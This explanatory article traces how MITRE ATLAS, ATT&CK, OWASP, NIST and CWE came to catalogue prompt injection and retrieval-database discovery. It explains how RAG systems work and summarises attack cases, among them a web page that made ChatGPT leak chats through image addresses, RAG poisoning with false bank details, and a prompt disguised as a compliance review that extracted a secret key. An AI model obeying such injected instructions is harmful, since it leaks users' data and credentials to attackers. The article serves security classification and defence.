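# Prompt injection and the discovery of retrieval databases in AI threat catalogues

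## What are threat catalogues, prompts and retrieval databases?

A threat catalogue is a public, structured list of the methods attackers use against computer systems, or of the risks those systems face. Security teams consult these catalogues when designing and testing systems and when describing incidents to other teams. Several catalogues now cover artificial intelligence, including two kinds of attack on applications built around large language models. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies input that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In retrieval database discovery, a term covering several catalogue entries, an attacker learns that a model can search a connected document collection, which sources supply the collection, or what it contains. To understand either attack, a reader needs to know how the catalogues work, what text a language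 model receives before it answers, and how documents get into that text.

### Threat catalogues and their structure

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled its AI catalogue on an earlier one, ATT&CK. Its researchers started ATT&CK in 2013 as a list of what intruders do once inside a network. They needed the list for FMX, a project that used data from computers on Windows networks to spot such intruders. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the list gave the project's attackers and defenders a common language.

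The main benefit of a catalogue is still a common language. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks reports from its own practice that teams without one tend to overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. In threat modelling, engineers go through the catalogue before a system is built and ask which of the attacks could reach it. In testing, a red team (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) picks attacks from the catalogue to imitate. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe scripted exercises of this sort, the first of which included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. For detection, analysts tag each alarm rule with the identifier of the attack it should catch, so they can see which attacks no rule covers.

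Many catalogues take the form of a matrix. Each column is a tactic, which is the attacker's goal at one stage, and the cells below it list techniques for reaching that goal. In MITRE's standard example, the tactic is Credential Access, and one technique under it is credential dumping, in which the intruder copies login secrets stored on the machine. A sub-technique is a more specific version of the method, such as reading one particular Windows store, the Local Security Authority secrets. MITRE calls what a particular intruder did on a particular occasion, with a particular tool, a procedure.

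ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, has the same structure. The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) gives phishing the identifier AML.T0052. Its two sub-techniques, AML.T0052.000 and AML.T0052.001, cover using a language model to talk people into revealing secrets and using faked voices or video. Phishing appears in two columns, Initial Access and Lateral Movement, because a deceptive message can get an attacker into an organisation or, later, from one part of it to another. A technique's column therefore records what an attacker might want from the technique and is not part of its definition. Prompt injection, AML.T0051, appears in only one column, Execution.

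The matrix has sixteen columns. The first is Reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information to plan an operation. The tenth is Discovery, which usually means exploring a system after getting some foothold in it. This difference matters for attacks on document collections. The left-to-right order is only a rough guide to the course of an attack. MITRE states that ATT&CK's tactics are unordered and that a single intrusion may not include them all.

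Mitigations and case studies are also linked to the techniques. A mitigation is a defensive measure with its own identifier. AML.M0026, for example, is to give a privileged AI agent only the permissions its tasks require. A case study describes an incident or an exercise as a series of steps and matches the steps to techniques. Since October 2021, the pages for individual techniques have included examples from those steps (MITRE, 2021), so readers can see how somebody used a technique.

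### Four catalogues compared

ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud services, with separate matrices for mobile devices and industrial control systems.

ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems and is much smaller. It had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 and has grown since. Fourteen of its sixteen tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers gaining any kind of access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on one.

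OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of risks for developers and security teams. OWASP (2026) links the risks in the current edition to entries in ATLAS and other frameworks. Prompt injection ranks first and "vector and embedding weaknesses", the category closest to retrieval databases, ranks ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A rank shows a risk's priority but not the stage of an attack at which it arises, which a matrix is designed to show.

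NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It doesn't set out attacks as a sequence of steps, and one attack can appear under several goals. Indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the model reads, appears under three goals: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output and breaching privacy.

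### Maturity grades

A list of attacks can mix what criminals do every week with what one laboratory managed once. MITRE therefore gives each ATLAS technique a maturity grade, a label for the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced the grades with these definitions:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
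- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

Users of the ATLAS website can filter the matrix by grade, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to separate emerging threats from mature ones. But the grades are coarse. One real incident is enough for Realized, so the label doesn't indicate how often an attack happens, how often it succeeds or how much it harms the victim.

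The grades also need to be read alongside the text of the entry. In the phishing family, the parent technique is graded Realized, phishing by a chatting language model is Demonstrated, and phishing with faked voices or video is only Feasible. Yet MITRE lists several reported frauds under that last entry, including one said to have cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The grade may have lagged behind the text, or MITRE may be applying its definition strictly, since Realized requires an incident aimed at an AI-enabled system and the victims of these frauds were people. Either way, someone who filtered by grade alone would think this well-documented crime had only been shown in the laboratory.

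### What goes into a prompt

A large language model receives text and produces more text. The prompt is everything it receives before it answers, and the user's question is often a small part of that. A developer writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the model's job, tone and limits. The application adds the user's request and, in a chat, the earlier turns of the conversation. It may also add passages from documents or the results of a tool such as a web search.

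Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial assistant. The system prompt is an instruction to be helpful and concise. The user has asked about a company's net income in the first quarter of 2020, has received a figure, and now asks about "their" operating cash flow. The model couldn't answer that last question on its own, because it doesn't identify the company. The application therefore also sends the earlier exchange, which identifies the company, and extracts from the company's results, fetched from a database, which supply the figures.

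All this material reaches the model as one sequence. Developers usually put labels or separators between the parts, but the model has no separate inputs for instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this fact. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

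An AI agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as email, search or code execution. It works in a loop in which the model's output selects a tool, the application runs the tool, and the result goes back into the prompt for the next step. After ten steps, most of the agent's prompt may be text that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

### How a retrieval system finds its documents

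A model learns from its training data, which does not normally include a company's leave policy or last week's email. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies such information by fetching passages from a document collection and adding them to the prompt. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* defines RAG as combining a pre-trained language model with external knowledge sources.

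Suppose a company has a typical AI assistant. Employees type questions into a chat window, and the assistant answers them by searching the company's internal files and email. In its basic form, it can only read and reply. If the company also lets it send messages or open web pages, it becomes an agent. The collection it searches includes material from many departments and, through email, from people outside the company.

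Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. The software first copies files from the shared drive and messages from the mailboxes, and checks periodically for new ones. It then splits each document into pieces, often of a few hundred words, because a whole staff handbook would leave too little room for anything else in the prompt, and a short passage is easier to match to a specific question. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception, so developers often let neighbouring pieces overlap.

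The software then passes each piece through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is trained to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so "annual leave" and "holiday allowance" should end up close together even though they share no words. An index stores the vectors in a form that a program can search quickly, along with the text of each piece and details such as the file name, author and date. This indexed collection is the retrieval database.

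Now an employee asks how much notice to give before parental leave. The system passes the question through the same embedding model and compares the resulting vector with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query vector $q$ and a passage vector $p$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. If every vector has length 1, the bottom is 1 and the dot product alone gives the similarity. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

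To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each vector has two numbers, the question becomes (1, 0), and the database holds three passages.

| Passage | Vector | Dot product with (1, 0) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental leave policy | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Email from a manager about holiday cover | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions for the office printer | (0, 1) | 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 | 0 |

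The developer has set the system to take the two nearest passages, so it picks the policy and the email and leaves out the printer instructions. With millions of passages, an exact comparison with every one would be slow, so large systems generally use approximate methods that occasionally miss one of the nearest passages. Many also run a keyword search and merge its results with those of the vector search.

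The application no longer needs the vectors and does not pass them to the model. It places the text of the two chosen passages in the prompt, along with the system prompt and the employee's question. The model uses this prompt to write its answer and may name the files it drew on. Naming them helps the employee check the answer, but it also reveals that those files are in the database.

The system picks the highest-scoring passages, even if their scores are low. If the developer had asked for three passages, the printer instructions would have entered the prompt with a similarity of 0, because no other passage was left. Some systems set a minimum score to prevent this. The score also doesn't depend on who wrote a passage, whether it is true, or whether this employee has the right to read it. A stranger's message or a confidential file that is as close to the question as the official policy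 gets the same score. If the company wants its assistant to treat them differently, it has to build that into another part of the system.

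## How did these attacks enter the threat catalogues?

Microsoft, MITRE and eleven other organisations published the first threat matrix for AI in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Few companies then had a language model connected to other systems, and the matrix was not written with AI assistants of that kind in mind. Prompt injection reached the catalogues in 2023, and retrieval databases got entries of their own a year or more later. ATT&CK, the general catalogue of computer attacks, added prompt injection only in October 2026.

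| Date | Catalogue | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, later ATLAS | First version, with no technique for prompts or retrieval |
| August 2023 | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Prompt injection, in first place |
| October 2023 | ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection |
| January 2024 | NIST AI 100-2 | Direct and indirect prompt injection |
| November 2024 | CWE | CWE-1427, the software flaw behind prompt injection |
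| November 2024 | OWASP, 2025 edition | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| March 2025 | ATLAS | Entries on finding and poisoning the sources of a RAG system |
| September 2025 | ATLAS | Entries on AI agents and the data they can reach |
| October 2026 | ATT&CK v20 | Prompt injection |

### A matrix for classifiers

The 2020 catalogue was called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft and his colleagues had earlier interviewed 28 organisations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The matrix was meant for those organisations' security analysts. Most analysts already knew ATT&CK, so the matrix used the ATT&CK layout and listed attacks on machine learning next to ordinary intrusion methods.

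Much of the machine learning in use at the time classified things, as spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems do, and the attacks in the matrix suited such systems. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model's training data. Language models hardly featured. One case study covered two students who rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-2 before the company had released the full version, but it involved copying a model rather than giving it instructions.

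Another case was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because users had taught it to post abuse. Of the cases in the early catalogue, Tay comes closest to prompt injection, since its attackers used only text. But they relied on Tay learning from its conversations, so the case counted as poisoning. The 2020 matrix had no technique for prompt injection, in which the attacker's text works because it is in the prompt and the model itself does not change.

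MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021, the month of the earliest update it lists for the website. In MITRE's data file, the two tactics specific to AI date from May 2021, and ten more, including Reconnaissance, Discovery and Collection, date from 24 January 2022. The matrix therefore had tactics (its column headings) that suit attacks on retrieval databases about three years before MITRE listed any such attacks under them.

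### 2023: prompt injection

In September 2022, the engineer Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a user could make GPT-3 abandon its developer's instructions by typing contrary ones, and the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), however, a report from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, dates research on prompt injection to 2013. Language models that followed written instructions did not exist then, so the date probably refers to early work on evasion published that year.

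At first the attack mostly produced embarrassing text. By the summer of 2023, developers had connected models to web pages, email and programs that run code, so an attacker who controlled the model could do more with it. This prompted the new ATLAS entries. In their 6 November announcement, MITRE (2023) and Microsoft said they wanted to describe realistically the fast-growing number of ways to attack systems built on language models, which consumers and organisations were adopting quickly. Other members of the ATLAS community, which included well over 100 organisations, gave feedback on the drafts.

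The release came out in October and included LLM Prompt Injection. MITRE and Microsoft based the new entries on cases from 2023, three of which appear in the announcement.

The most important case for prompt injection was the ChatGPT plugin privacy leak. A plugin was an add-on that let ChatGPT use an outside service, for example to fetch web pages. The security researcher Johann Rehberger put instructions for the model on his own web page. When a user asked ChatGPT to read the page through a plugin, the page's text entered the prompt, and the model followed the instructions, copying the user's conversation into the web address of an image. When the chat window tried to load the image, it sent the conversation to the server at that address.

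The user in this case did nothing wrong and typed an ordinary prompt. The attacker never had an account on the victim's system, touched the model's training data or prompted the model directly. Neither evasion nor poisoning describes this attack, so MITRE needed to add a new technique and separate injection by a user from injection through content the model reads.

In the next case, MathGPT, the injection came from a user. This website answered mathematical questions by having GPT-3 write a short program, which the site then ran. An attacker could type a request that led the model to write a program that read the server's settings, including the secret key for the site's paid GPT-3 account. A thief could have run up charges on that account or taken the service down. The site's operator fixed the flaw after learning of it. MITRE created the tactic Credential Access on 25 October 2023, and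 the MathGPT case fits it well.

PoisonGPT, the remaining case, was a tampered model rather than an injection attack. Its makers altered a model to give false facts and uploaded it to the largest public site for sharing models, to show that people could download such a model without knowing it had been tampered with.

Researchers carried out all three as demonstrations, and MITRE named no victim who had lost money or data. The demonstrations still qualified for ATLAS, which MITRE builds from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. The plugin leak was good evidence that prompt injection worked against a product with many millions of users, but not that criminals were using the method.

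The 2023 release also contained LLM Data Leakage, a technique for getting a model to reveal private information, including information from connected data sources. That technique could have covered extracting documents from a retrieval database. But no technique covered how an attacker learned that the database existed, or which files and mailboxes supplied its contents.

### March 2025: retrieval databases

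Entries on those matters came from Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. In October 2024 it launched the GenAI Attacks Matrix, an open-source catalogue built on ATLAS. In March 2025 MITRE added eight techniques and several sub-techniques from it to ATLAS. In *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, Zenity Labs, the company's research group, traces the techniques to an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which an outsider gets it to give an employee the wrong bank details for a payment.

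The group split this attack into separate techniques. The outsider must first find out which sources the assistant searches (Gather RAG-Indexed Targets). The outsider then writes a text that will match the question an employee is likely to ask (Retrieval Content Crafting) and gets it into one of those sources (RAG Poisoning). The outsider may also write the text so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate, genuine document (False RAG Entry Injection). Knowing the markers that the system puts between documents helps with this, and the group made finding them a sub-technique. The other techniques cover hiding the injected text, refining it and making the assistant's answer look trustworthy, for example with a citation to a real file.

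On this reading, retrieval database discovery first got its own entry because an attacker needs it to target another attack. In its description of Gather RAG-Indexed Targets, Zenity Labs explains that an attacker who has pinpointed the sources can concentrate on poisoning them, and does not mention reading confidential documents.

Zenity has a commercial interest in such a list, because its customers may want protection against each new technique. Others can test the techniques, so this interest is no reason to doubt them, but it is a reason not to rely on how many there are. Zenity Labs developed all eight from one attack on one product, yet they look like separate threats in a matrix. Another company might have divided the same attack into three.

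### September 2025 onwards: agents

The next batch followed in September 2025. Zenity had extended its work into an AI Agents Attack Matrix, and by its count, it and MITRE brought over fourteen techniques and sub-techniques from that matrix. MITRE's release notes list a fifteenth, Triggered, which is a new kind of prompt injection that a user's action or a system event sets off.

MITRE announced Triggered in September 2025, according to its release notes. These notes are a better guide to when an entry was announced than the creation dates in ATLAS's data file, which do not follow the releases. For instance, the tactic Command and Control has a creation date of 11 April 2024, although MITRE lists no update between March and October of that year.

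Three of the fourteen shared entries concern retrieval databases or the sources behind them. Embedded Knowledge covers finding out which data sources an agent can reach, perhaps from its configuration. RAG Databases covers prompting an AI service to fetch documents from such a database, which, according to Zenity, can hold most of an organisation's internal documents. RAG Credential Harvesting covers searching for passwords and keys that somebody left in a document and the software then indexed.

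The attacker in March was an outsider who had no access to the assistant and needed to know where to plant false bank details. In these September entries, the attacker can already use the assistant, or the system it runs on, and wants to know what they can get out of it. Zenity attributed the change to organisations giving central chat services access to their internal data, which made those services more valuable to attackers.

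In this release, MITRE also renamed the technique LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. OpenAI had retired ChatGPT's plugins the year before, but the danger Rehberger had shown with them now applied to any tool an agent could call. A month later, on 27 October 2025, MITRE created a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, for attackers who move from one part of an AI system to another. Its description lists vector databases among their possible destinations and describes agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

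Zenity continued to contribute in 2026, helping with the year's first update on a technique called AI Service API and its case study, SesameOp. This malware was a real backdoor that secretly received commands through one of OpenAI's APIs, and its operators did not have to deceive any model.

Other companies also had a large part in the catalogue's growth. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with and for its member companies, began a project called Secure AI in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter name sixteen participating companies, including Microsoft, Siemens, five banks and several sellers of security products. By April 2026 the project had helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also moved ATLAS to monthly releases so that new attacks would be added sooner. Techniques in the July 2026 version, numbered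 2026.07, have labels for the kind of system they concern, such as predictive, generative or agentic AI. These three labels correspond fairly closely to what the contributors were worried about in 2020, 2023 and 2025.

### OWASP, NIST and CWE

OWASP listed prompt injection before MITRE did. It ranked prompt injection first in the first edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which came out in August 2023, about two months before the ATLAS release. It did so again in the 2025 edition, published in November 2024, and in the August 2026 edition. The ranking has also reached readers well beyond software developers, including through a Help Net Security article for American state governments. In a 2025 survey, 82 per cent of state chief information officers said their employees used generative AI in daily work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier.

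The attack's three consecutive first places show that the experts behind the list still consider it the top priority, but the rankings don't measure how often it happens.

None of the ten categories in OWASP's 2023 list was specifically about retrieval. OWASP added Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in eighth place in the 2025 edition because RAG had become a standard way to build applications and developers were asking how to secure it. Two groups using different methods identified the same gap within four months, since the March 2025 release of ATLAS followed that edition.

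In 2026 the retrieval category fell to ninth. This probably means little, since OWASP reordered most of the list. Excessive agency, the risk from giving a model more powers than it needs, rose from sixth to third, and improper output handling fell from fifth to last. The retrieval category is also broad. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, it includes AI memory and semantic search, and covers poisoned search results, extracted information and data that a developer has failed to keep separate. One example is close to retrieval database discovery. In a system shared by several customers, one may be able to infer things about another's documents even though everyone has to log in.

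The 2026 edition also has a category called hidden context exposure, which covers system prompts, tool descriptions and other text that developers give a model without meaning users to see it. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can find this text, and to keep passwords and keys out of it. A tool's description may show which document collection the tool searches, so an attacker can discover a retrieval database through a weakness that OWASP lists under a different number.

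NIST added prompt injection to its taxonomy in January 2024, in an edition of AI 100-2 that covered both generative AI and older kinds of model. That edition distinguished direct from indirect prompt injection. The March 2025 edition kept indirect prompt injection but put direct prompt injection into a broader class, direct prompting attacks, which covers anything a hostile user does by typing to the model. It also discussed AI agents. Neither edition has a counterpart to Gather RAG-Indexed Targets. That technique is usually a step towards another goal, and NIST's taxonomy is not organised by attack steps.

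MITRE also runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw that people use to classify the security holes they report in products. In November 2024 MITRE added CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". A product has this flaw if it builds prompts with outside text in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions.

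CWE-1427 belongs to the same family as the flaw behind SQL injection, which can make it seem easier to fix than it is. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately. Language models have no such separation, so developers cannot yet fully achieve the "neutralization" mentioned in the entry's title. The entry is still useful because it lets someone reporting a vulnerability in an assistant classify it as a product defect, for which the maker is responsible, as well as a possible attack.

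### 2026: the general catalogue

MITRE runs both ATLAS and ATT&CK, but ATT&CK listed prompt injection three years later than ATLAS did. ATT&CK's admission rules explain much of the delay. MITRE's *Contribute*, the instructions for proposing an entry, accepts only behaviour observed in real malicious intrusions. It excludes hypothetical techniques, "lab-only proofs of concept" and anything that only red teams have done. None of the cases that brought prompt injection into ATLAS in 2023 would have met this requirement.

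Version 19, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026, already featured AI prominently, but mainly as a tool for attackers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists new techniques for asking public AI services about a target and for generating content such as phishing messages, faked voices and false job advertisements. These techniques all target people or ordinary computer networks.

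That changelog lists prompt injection as an example under another technique, the use of invisible Unicode characters, which take up room in a file but do not show on the screen. An attacker can use them to hide instructions for a model in an email that looks harmless to the person reading it. The example is based on two 2025 articles about the method. It was much less useful to security teams than an entry would have been, because a team that wrote an alarm rule for prompt injection still had no ATT&CK identifier for it.

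Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. In its summary of the changes, MITRE distinguishes "AI-focused" from "AI-enabled" techniques and adds a campaign in which attackers used AI to help them break into Mexican government systems. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) reports that the additions include prompt injection and the use of AI agents to remove data. The catalogue for company networks and cloud services had five more techniques and four more sub-techniques than in April.

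Given MITRE's rule, the new entry amounts to a judgement that attackers have used prompt injection in real operations. A Realized grade in ATLAS reflects a similar judgement, but ATLAS can list a technique without it. Neither the entry nor the grade measures how often attackers use the technique.

In practice, the change affects people who do not specialise in AI. Suppose an attacker emails a company hidden instructions, the company's assistant follows them and forwards some files, and the attacker finds a password in the files and logs in to a server. Before October, an analyst needed ATLAS to describe the first part of this attack and ATT&CK for the rest. Now one catalogue can cover most of it, along with the groups and campaigns that MITRE has linked to each technique. Many security teams plan their alarms and exercises from ATT&CK alone, and can easily miss a technique that is only in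 ATLAS.

The two catalogues will still not match exactly. In April MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but the July release of ATLAS still had Defense Evasion as a single tactic. MITRE also releases main updates to ATT&CK about every six months and updates ATLAS every month, so new attacks on AI systems will generally appear in ATLAS first.

Retrieval databases do not appear in MITRE's summary of version 20, and adding them would be harder to justify than adding prompt injection was. MITRE will not create a technique for behaviour that an existing one already describes, and ATT&CK has long had Data from Information Repositories, which covers intruders who search a company's shared document stores. An intruder who gets an assistant to search the same stores gets much the same files. Anyone proposing a separate entry would have to show that real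 attackers do this, and that doing it through a model is different enough to need its own technique.

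## What exactly do the catalogue entries cover?

ATLAS divides the two attacks more finely than the other catalogues do. Its July 2026 release lists prompt injection as one technique with three sub-techniques, but has no technique called retrieval database discovery (MITRE, 2026). The acts this term covers fall under at least five entries in four columns of the matrix, so an analyst classifying one of these acts has to choose between entries.

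The table shows the main entries for both attacks and some others that are easy to confuse with them. It omits the "AML." prefix from each identifier and uses short names for the mitigations.

| Entry | Tactic | Maturity grade | Listed mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0051 LLM Prompt Injection | Execution | Realized | Production access control, guardrails, guidelines, alignment, logging, validation, red team |
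| T0051.000 Direct | Execution | Realized | Logging, validation, red team |
| T0051.001 Indirect | Execution | Demonstrated | Logging, validation, red team |
| T0051.002 Triggered | Execution | Demonstrated | Logging, validation, red team |
| T0054 LLM Jailbreak | Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation | Realized | Guardrails, guidelines, alignment, red team |
| T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Initial Access, Persistence | Demonstrated | None |
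| T0064 Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Reconnaissance | Demonstrated | Limited publication |
| T0069 Discover LLM System Information | Discovery | Demonstrated | Limited publication, storage access control, production access control, guardrails |
| T0084.000 Embedded Knowledge | Discovery | Demonstrated | None |
| T0085.000 RAG Databases | Collection | Demonstrated | Logging, privileged-agent permissions, single-user permissions, segmentation |
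| T0082 RAG Credential Harvesting | Credential Access | Demonstrated | Privileged-agent permissions, single-user permissions |
| T0070 RAG Poisoning | Persistence | Demonstrated | Guardrails, red team |
| T0071 False RAG Entry Injection | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated | Guardrails |

MITRE grades prompt injection as Realized, but of its three forms, only Direct has that grade. Indirect injection, which arrives in an email or a web page, is graded Demonstrated, so by July MITRE had not credited a real attacker with using it. The seven entries on retrieval databases are all graded Demonstrated too.

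### Prompt injection and its three forms

MITRE's description of prompt injection begins broadly, with malicious prompts that make a model "act in unintended ways". That wording alone might cover a trick question that produced a wrong sum. MITRE then adds, more narrowly, that attackers often design these prompts to make the model ignore some of its original instructions and follow theirs instead. This conflict between instructions is the better test of whether something belongs under the entry.

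MITRE puts prompt injection in the Execution column, which is an awkward fit because it defines that tactic as running malicious code, and an injected prompt is ordinary language that need not run any. The placement makes sense as an analogy, since the attacker's text steers the model somewhat as a program steers a computer. MITRE also describes injection as a way to get a first foothold, but leaves it out of the Initial Access column, where the entries cover how the text reaches the model. One of them, Drive-by Compromise, includes cases where an agent reads a web page while looking something up for its user.

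In direct injection, the attacker types the prompt as a user and can use it to get into a system or simply to misuse the model. In indirect injection, the prompt reaches the model through other content. The user can also be the victim of an indirect injection, and the attacker may have hidden the prompt from them.

Triggered injection is defined by what sets off the attack, so it can overlap with both of the others. Suppose a company's agent summarises every invoice as it arrives, and an attacker emails one containing hidden instructions. The injection is Indirect because the instructions came in a document, and Triggered because the email's arrival started the agent. MITRE's wording doesn't prevent an analyst from using both labels. MITRE restricts Triggered to agentic AI, so the label would not apply to an assistant that only answers questions.

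Two more entries cover parts of the same attack. Activation Triggers, in the Discovery column, describes finding out which events start an agent. Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, under Defense Evasion, describes prompts that tell a model to wait for a later message or keyword. Some systems block an agent's tools while untrusted text is in the prompt, and an attacker may get around this block by having the model act one turn later.

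### Jailbreaks and planted prompts

A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its safety training or guardrails should prevent. A prompt injection does not have to involve anything the model would normally refuse. For example, if an assistant forwards a file because a stranger's email contained instructions to do so, that is a prompt injection, but it requires no jailbreak if sending files is part of the assistant's job.

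A jailbreak can also happen without an injection. MITRE's jailbreak entry includes changes to the model itself, such as further training that reduces refusals. A person can do this to a downloaded model without writing a clever prompt.

Both entries cover cases where a user persuades a chatbot to write harmful content. MITRE gives harmful content as an example of what Direct injection can achieve, and lists telling a model to ignore its earlier constraints as a common jailbreak method. Jailbreak is the more informative label if the analyst cares mainly about the failed safety training.

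Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application covers an earlier step, in which the attacker puts a malicious prompt somewhere an AI system will probably read it. MITRE's examples include email, shared drives, service-desk tickets and images from which software extracts text. The prompt may sit there for a long time and affect several users or tools. This technique is complete once the text is in place, but Indirect injection happens only when a model reads the text and follows it.

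One of MITRE's case studies separates all three. Microsoft's security researchers tested a tool that runs Anthropic's model Claude on material from GitHub, a code-hosting site where outsiders can post comments. They placed a prompt in GitHub content that their own test set-up processed, and Claude followed it and revealed a secret key. MITRE classifies placing the prompt as Prompt Infiltration and Claude's following it as Indirect injection. The researchers disguised the prompt as a compliance review to get past Claude's reluctance to reveal keys, and MITRE classifies that part as a jailbreak. Anthropic fixed the flaw in May 2026.

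However, MITRE does not always follow its own wording. In the MathGPT case, somebody typed prompts into a public website and the model acted on them at once. MITRE lists both Direct injection and Prompt Infiltration among the steps, although it describes Prompt Infiltration as planting text for an AI to take in later. An analyst who searched ATLAS for planted prompts would therefore also find this case.

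### The entries on retrieval databases

No single entry covers a retrieval database's existence, its sources and its contents.

An attacker may learn that a database exists through Discover LLM System Information, an entry that covers learning how a developer has set up a model, including the system prompt, the characters that separate parts of the prompt, and keywords such as function names. MITRE mentions the separators that RAG applications put between retrieved text and the user's request. Separators and function names can both show that the model searches company documents, though they don't contain the documents themselves. A related entry, Tool Definitions, covers learning which tools an agent has, and MITRE notes that these may reveal a connection to document stores such as OneDrive or SharePoint.

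Two entries cover the sources. Gather RAG-Indexed Targets, in the Reconnaissance column, is mainly preparation for poisoning. The attacker can read public documentation, or use the system and watch for references to outside data. Embedded Knowledge, in the Discovery column, covers the sources a particular agent can use, and MITRE gives it a wider purpose. An attacker who maps these sources can work out what the agent is for, find valuable targets and perhaps expose confidential material.

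The RAG Databases entry covers the contents of the database, and RAG Credential Harvesting covers any passwords and keys stored there. Both entries describe taking information, and MITRE lists them under Collection and Credential Access respectively. In practice they also belong with discovery, because reading a document is the surest way to learn that the database contains it.

MITRE has not since added an entry named for the discovery of RAG databases. None of the nine techniques and seven sub-techniques in the Discovery column has such a name, and the highest-numbered technique in the July release, T0115, covers publishing tampered datasets, models and tools. The catalogue also has no obvious entry for working out from a model's answers whether a particular document is in the database. MITRE's entry for that kind of inference concerns training examples, so Embedded Knowledge is probably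 the closest match.

Two further entries cover adding content to the database. RAG Poisoning covers planting a document, and False RAG Entry Injection covers disguising part of a document as a separate search result. A defender cannot delete the false result directly because it exists only inside that document.

### Four cases at the company assistant

The boundaries are easier to see with the company assistant described earlier.

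An outsider might find a public help page that lists the internal sites the assistant indexes. This fits the entry Gather RAG-Indexed Targets, for which MITRE names public documentation as one of the places to look. If the outsider found the list in published source code instead, the entry Code Repositories would also fit, because MITRE mentions this kind of search as a route to RAG-indexed targets. In either case, the company's logs may show nothing, because the outsider hasn't interacted with the assistant.

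Asking an assistant which folders it searches fits Gather RAG-Indexed Targets, because that entry's description includes interacting with the system. Embedded Knowledge also fits if the assistant is an agent, since its parent entry, Discover AI Agent Configuration, explicitly includes asking an agent what tools it has. MITRE labels Embedded Knowledge as applying only to agentic AI, so Gather RAG-Indexed Targets is the better choice for an assistant that just reads and replies.

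For an agent, the attacker's position can determine whether questioning it counts as Reconnaissance or Discovery. A member of the public who questions a customer chatbot is usually still planning, so this is Reconnaissance. Someone who questions an internal assistant through a hijacked employee account already has a foothold, so this is Discovery. If the answer also repeats part of the system prompt, Discover LLM System Information applies too.

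If a user asks an assistant for a salary file and the assistant fetches it from its index, the main entry is RAG Databases. The request need not be an injection, since a plain question is enough when the system has no rule against answering it. If the user works in payroll, there may be no attack. Direct injection also applies if the developer told the model never to discuss salaries and the user persuaded it to ignore that instruction.

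LLM Data Leakage also fits because it extends to connected data sources. It is under Exfiltration, which covers getting stolen data out, while RAG Databases is under Collection, which covers gathering data. An attacker using a chat assistant can do both by reading one answer.

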